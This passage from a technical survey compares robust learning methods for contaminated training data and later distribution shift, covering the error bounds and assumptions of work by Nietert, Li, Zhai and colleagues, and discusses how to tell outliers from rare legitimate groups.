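Nietert and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor for all such losses. With ε = 1%, d = 10,000, L = 1 and ρ = 0, the bound is about 10. If the loss depends on only k linear combinations of the data, √(kε) replaces √(dε). A linear model's loss depends on two, the prediction and the true outcome, so the bound falls to about 0.14.

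### Contaminated data and a later shift

Li and colleagues model contamination and a later distribution shift separately. An adversary first replaces a share ε of the training records. After training, the inputs may move by an average distance of at most ρ, measured from the clean distribution rather than the contaminated one. The setting reduces to ordinary robust learning when ρ = 0 and to distributionally robust optimization (DRO) when ε = 0.

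They consider linear models with coefficients w and a convex loss that changes by at most ζ per unit change in the prediction. Examples are the absolute error, the hinge loss and the logistic loss. For these, a known result gives the worst expected loss after the shift exactly:

expected loss on clean data + ρ·ζ·‖w‖.

The second term is a penalty that does not depend on the data, so bad records cannot inflate it. The algorithm minimizes the sum of the two terms, and each step needs only one weighted average of the training inputs. A robust mean estimator provides that average despite the bad records.

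With on the order of d/ε records, up to logarithmic factors, the trained model's worst-case loss exceeds the best possible by at most the order of

σ·ζ·‖w*‖·√ε,

where w* is the best model and σ² bounds the variance of the clean inputs in every direction. The dimension affects the number of records but not the final error. The guarantee needs no assumption about the labels.

The bound becomes useless when ‖w*‖ is large. A model with all-zero coefficients has a hinge loss of 1 under any shift. If σ, ζ and the unknown constant are all 1 and ‖w*‖ is 10, the error term alone reaches 1 at 1% contamination, so the theorem no longer guarantees a lower loss than the zero model's. Under an extra assumption about how the inputs spread out, the bound for the hinge loss becomes one of order ε^(1/4), or about 0.3 at 1% contamination.

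The later shift is also limited in that inputs move but labels stay the same. It does not cover a large change in the size of a rare group, which DORO is meant to handle. Protecting rare groups means giving more weight to high losses, which is when bad records do the most harm.

Li and colleagues make three objections to using the outlier-robust Wasserstein method on contaminated training data:

- Its error bound grows with the dimension.
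- For estimating a mean with squared loss, its objective is infinite if the ball uses the ordinary average distance.
- As ρ goes to zero, its objective turns into a form of CVaR, which is itself sensitive to outliers.

The first objection is right in general but is much weaker for linear models, where √(kε) applies. The other two objections apply to versions without an effective moment condition. Li and colleagues regard that condition as an aid to computation, but Nietert and colleagues include it in their definition and say that meaningful guarantees require it. If the variance is bounded, the worst-case squared loss is finite. The newer method still has an advantage, because the fast version of the Wasserstein method for low-dimensional losses covers only additive contamination and does not allow for a later shift.

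### An outlier or a rare case

No method can determine from the data alone whether a high-loss example is an error or a rare legitimate case. In the example with models A and B, if the 1% of examples on which A has a loss of 100 are typing errors, the developer should choose A, which has a loss of 1 on all real cases. If they are correct records of a small group of people, A fails that group, and a developer who wants to protect the group should choose B. The training data are identical in both cases, so more of the same data would not help.

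A high loss is not a reliable sign of contamination. In an experiment in *Robust-by-Design Distributional Learning from Contaminated Samples* (2026), the bad records lay within the normal range of the data, and methods that downweight large errors failed. In such a case, discarding the records with the highest losses can remove unusual but correct data and keep the bad records.

The developer therefore has to supply information from elsewhere.

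| Method | Contamination it allows | Later change it allows | What the developer must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues | Additive | Different mix of groups | Upper limit on ε, size of the smallest group, group labels for validation |
| Nietert and colleagues | Small movements, then arbitrary corruption | None | Size of the movements, and either ε or the variance of the clean data |
| Li and colleagues | Replacement | Small movements of inputs | ε, size of the later movements, limits on the variance and on ‖w*‖ |

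A rough upper limit on ε is often enough, though it loosens the guarantee. With DORO, however, setting ε too high can remove the very data the method was supposed to protect. If the developer sets ε to 1% and a legitimate group makes up 1% of the data, DORO may discard the whole group.

An audit can supply some of the missing information if the auditor can check records against an independent source. As with the machine tests, if 300 randomly chosen records contained no errors, the auditor could put an upper bound of about 1% on ε. The same sample would contain only about three members of a group that makes up 1% of the population, so the developer would have to look for such groups separately.
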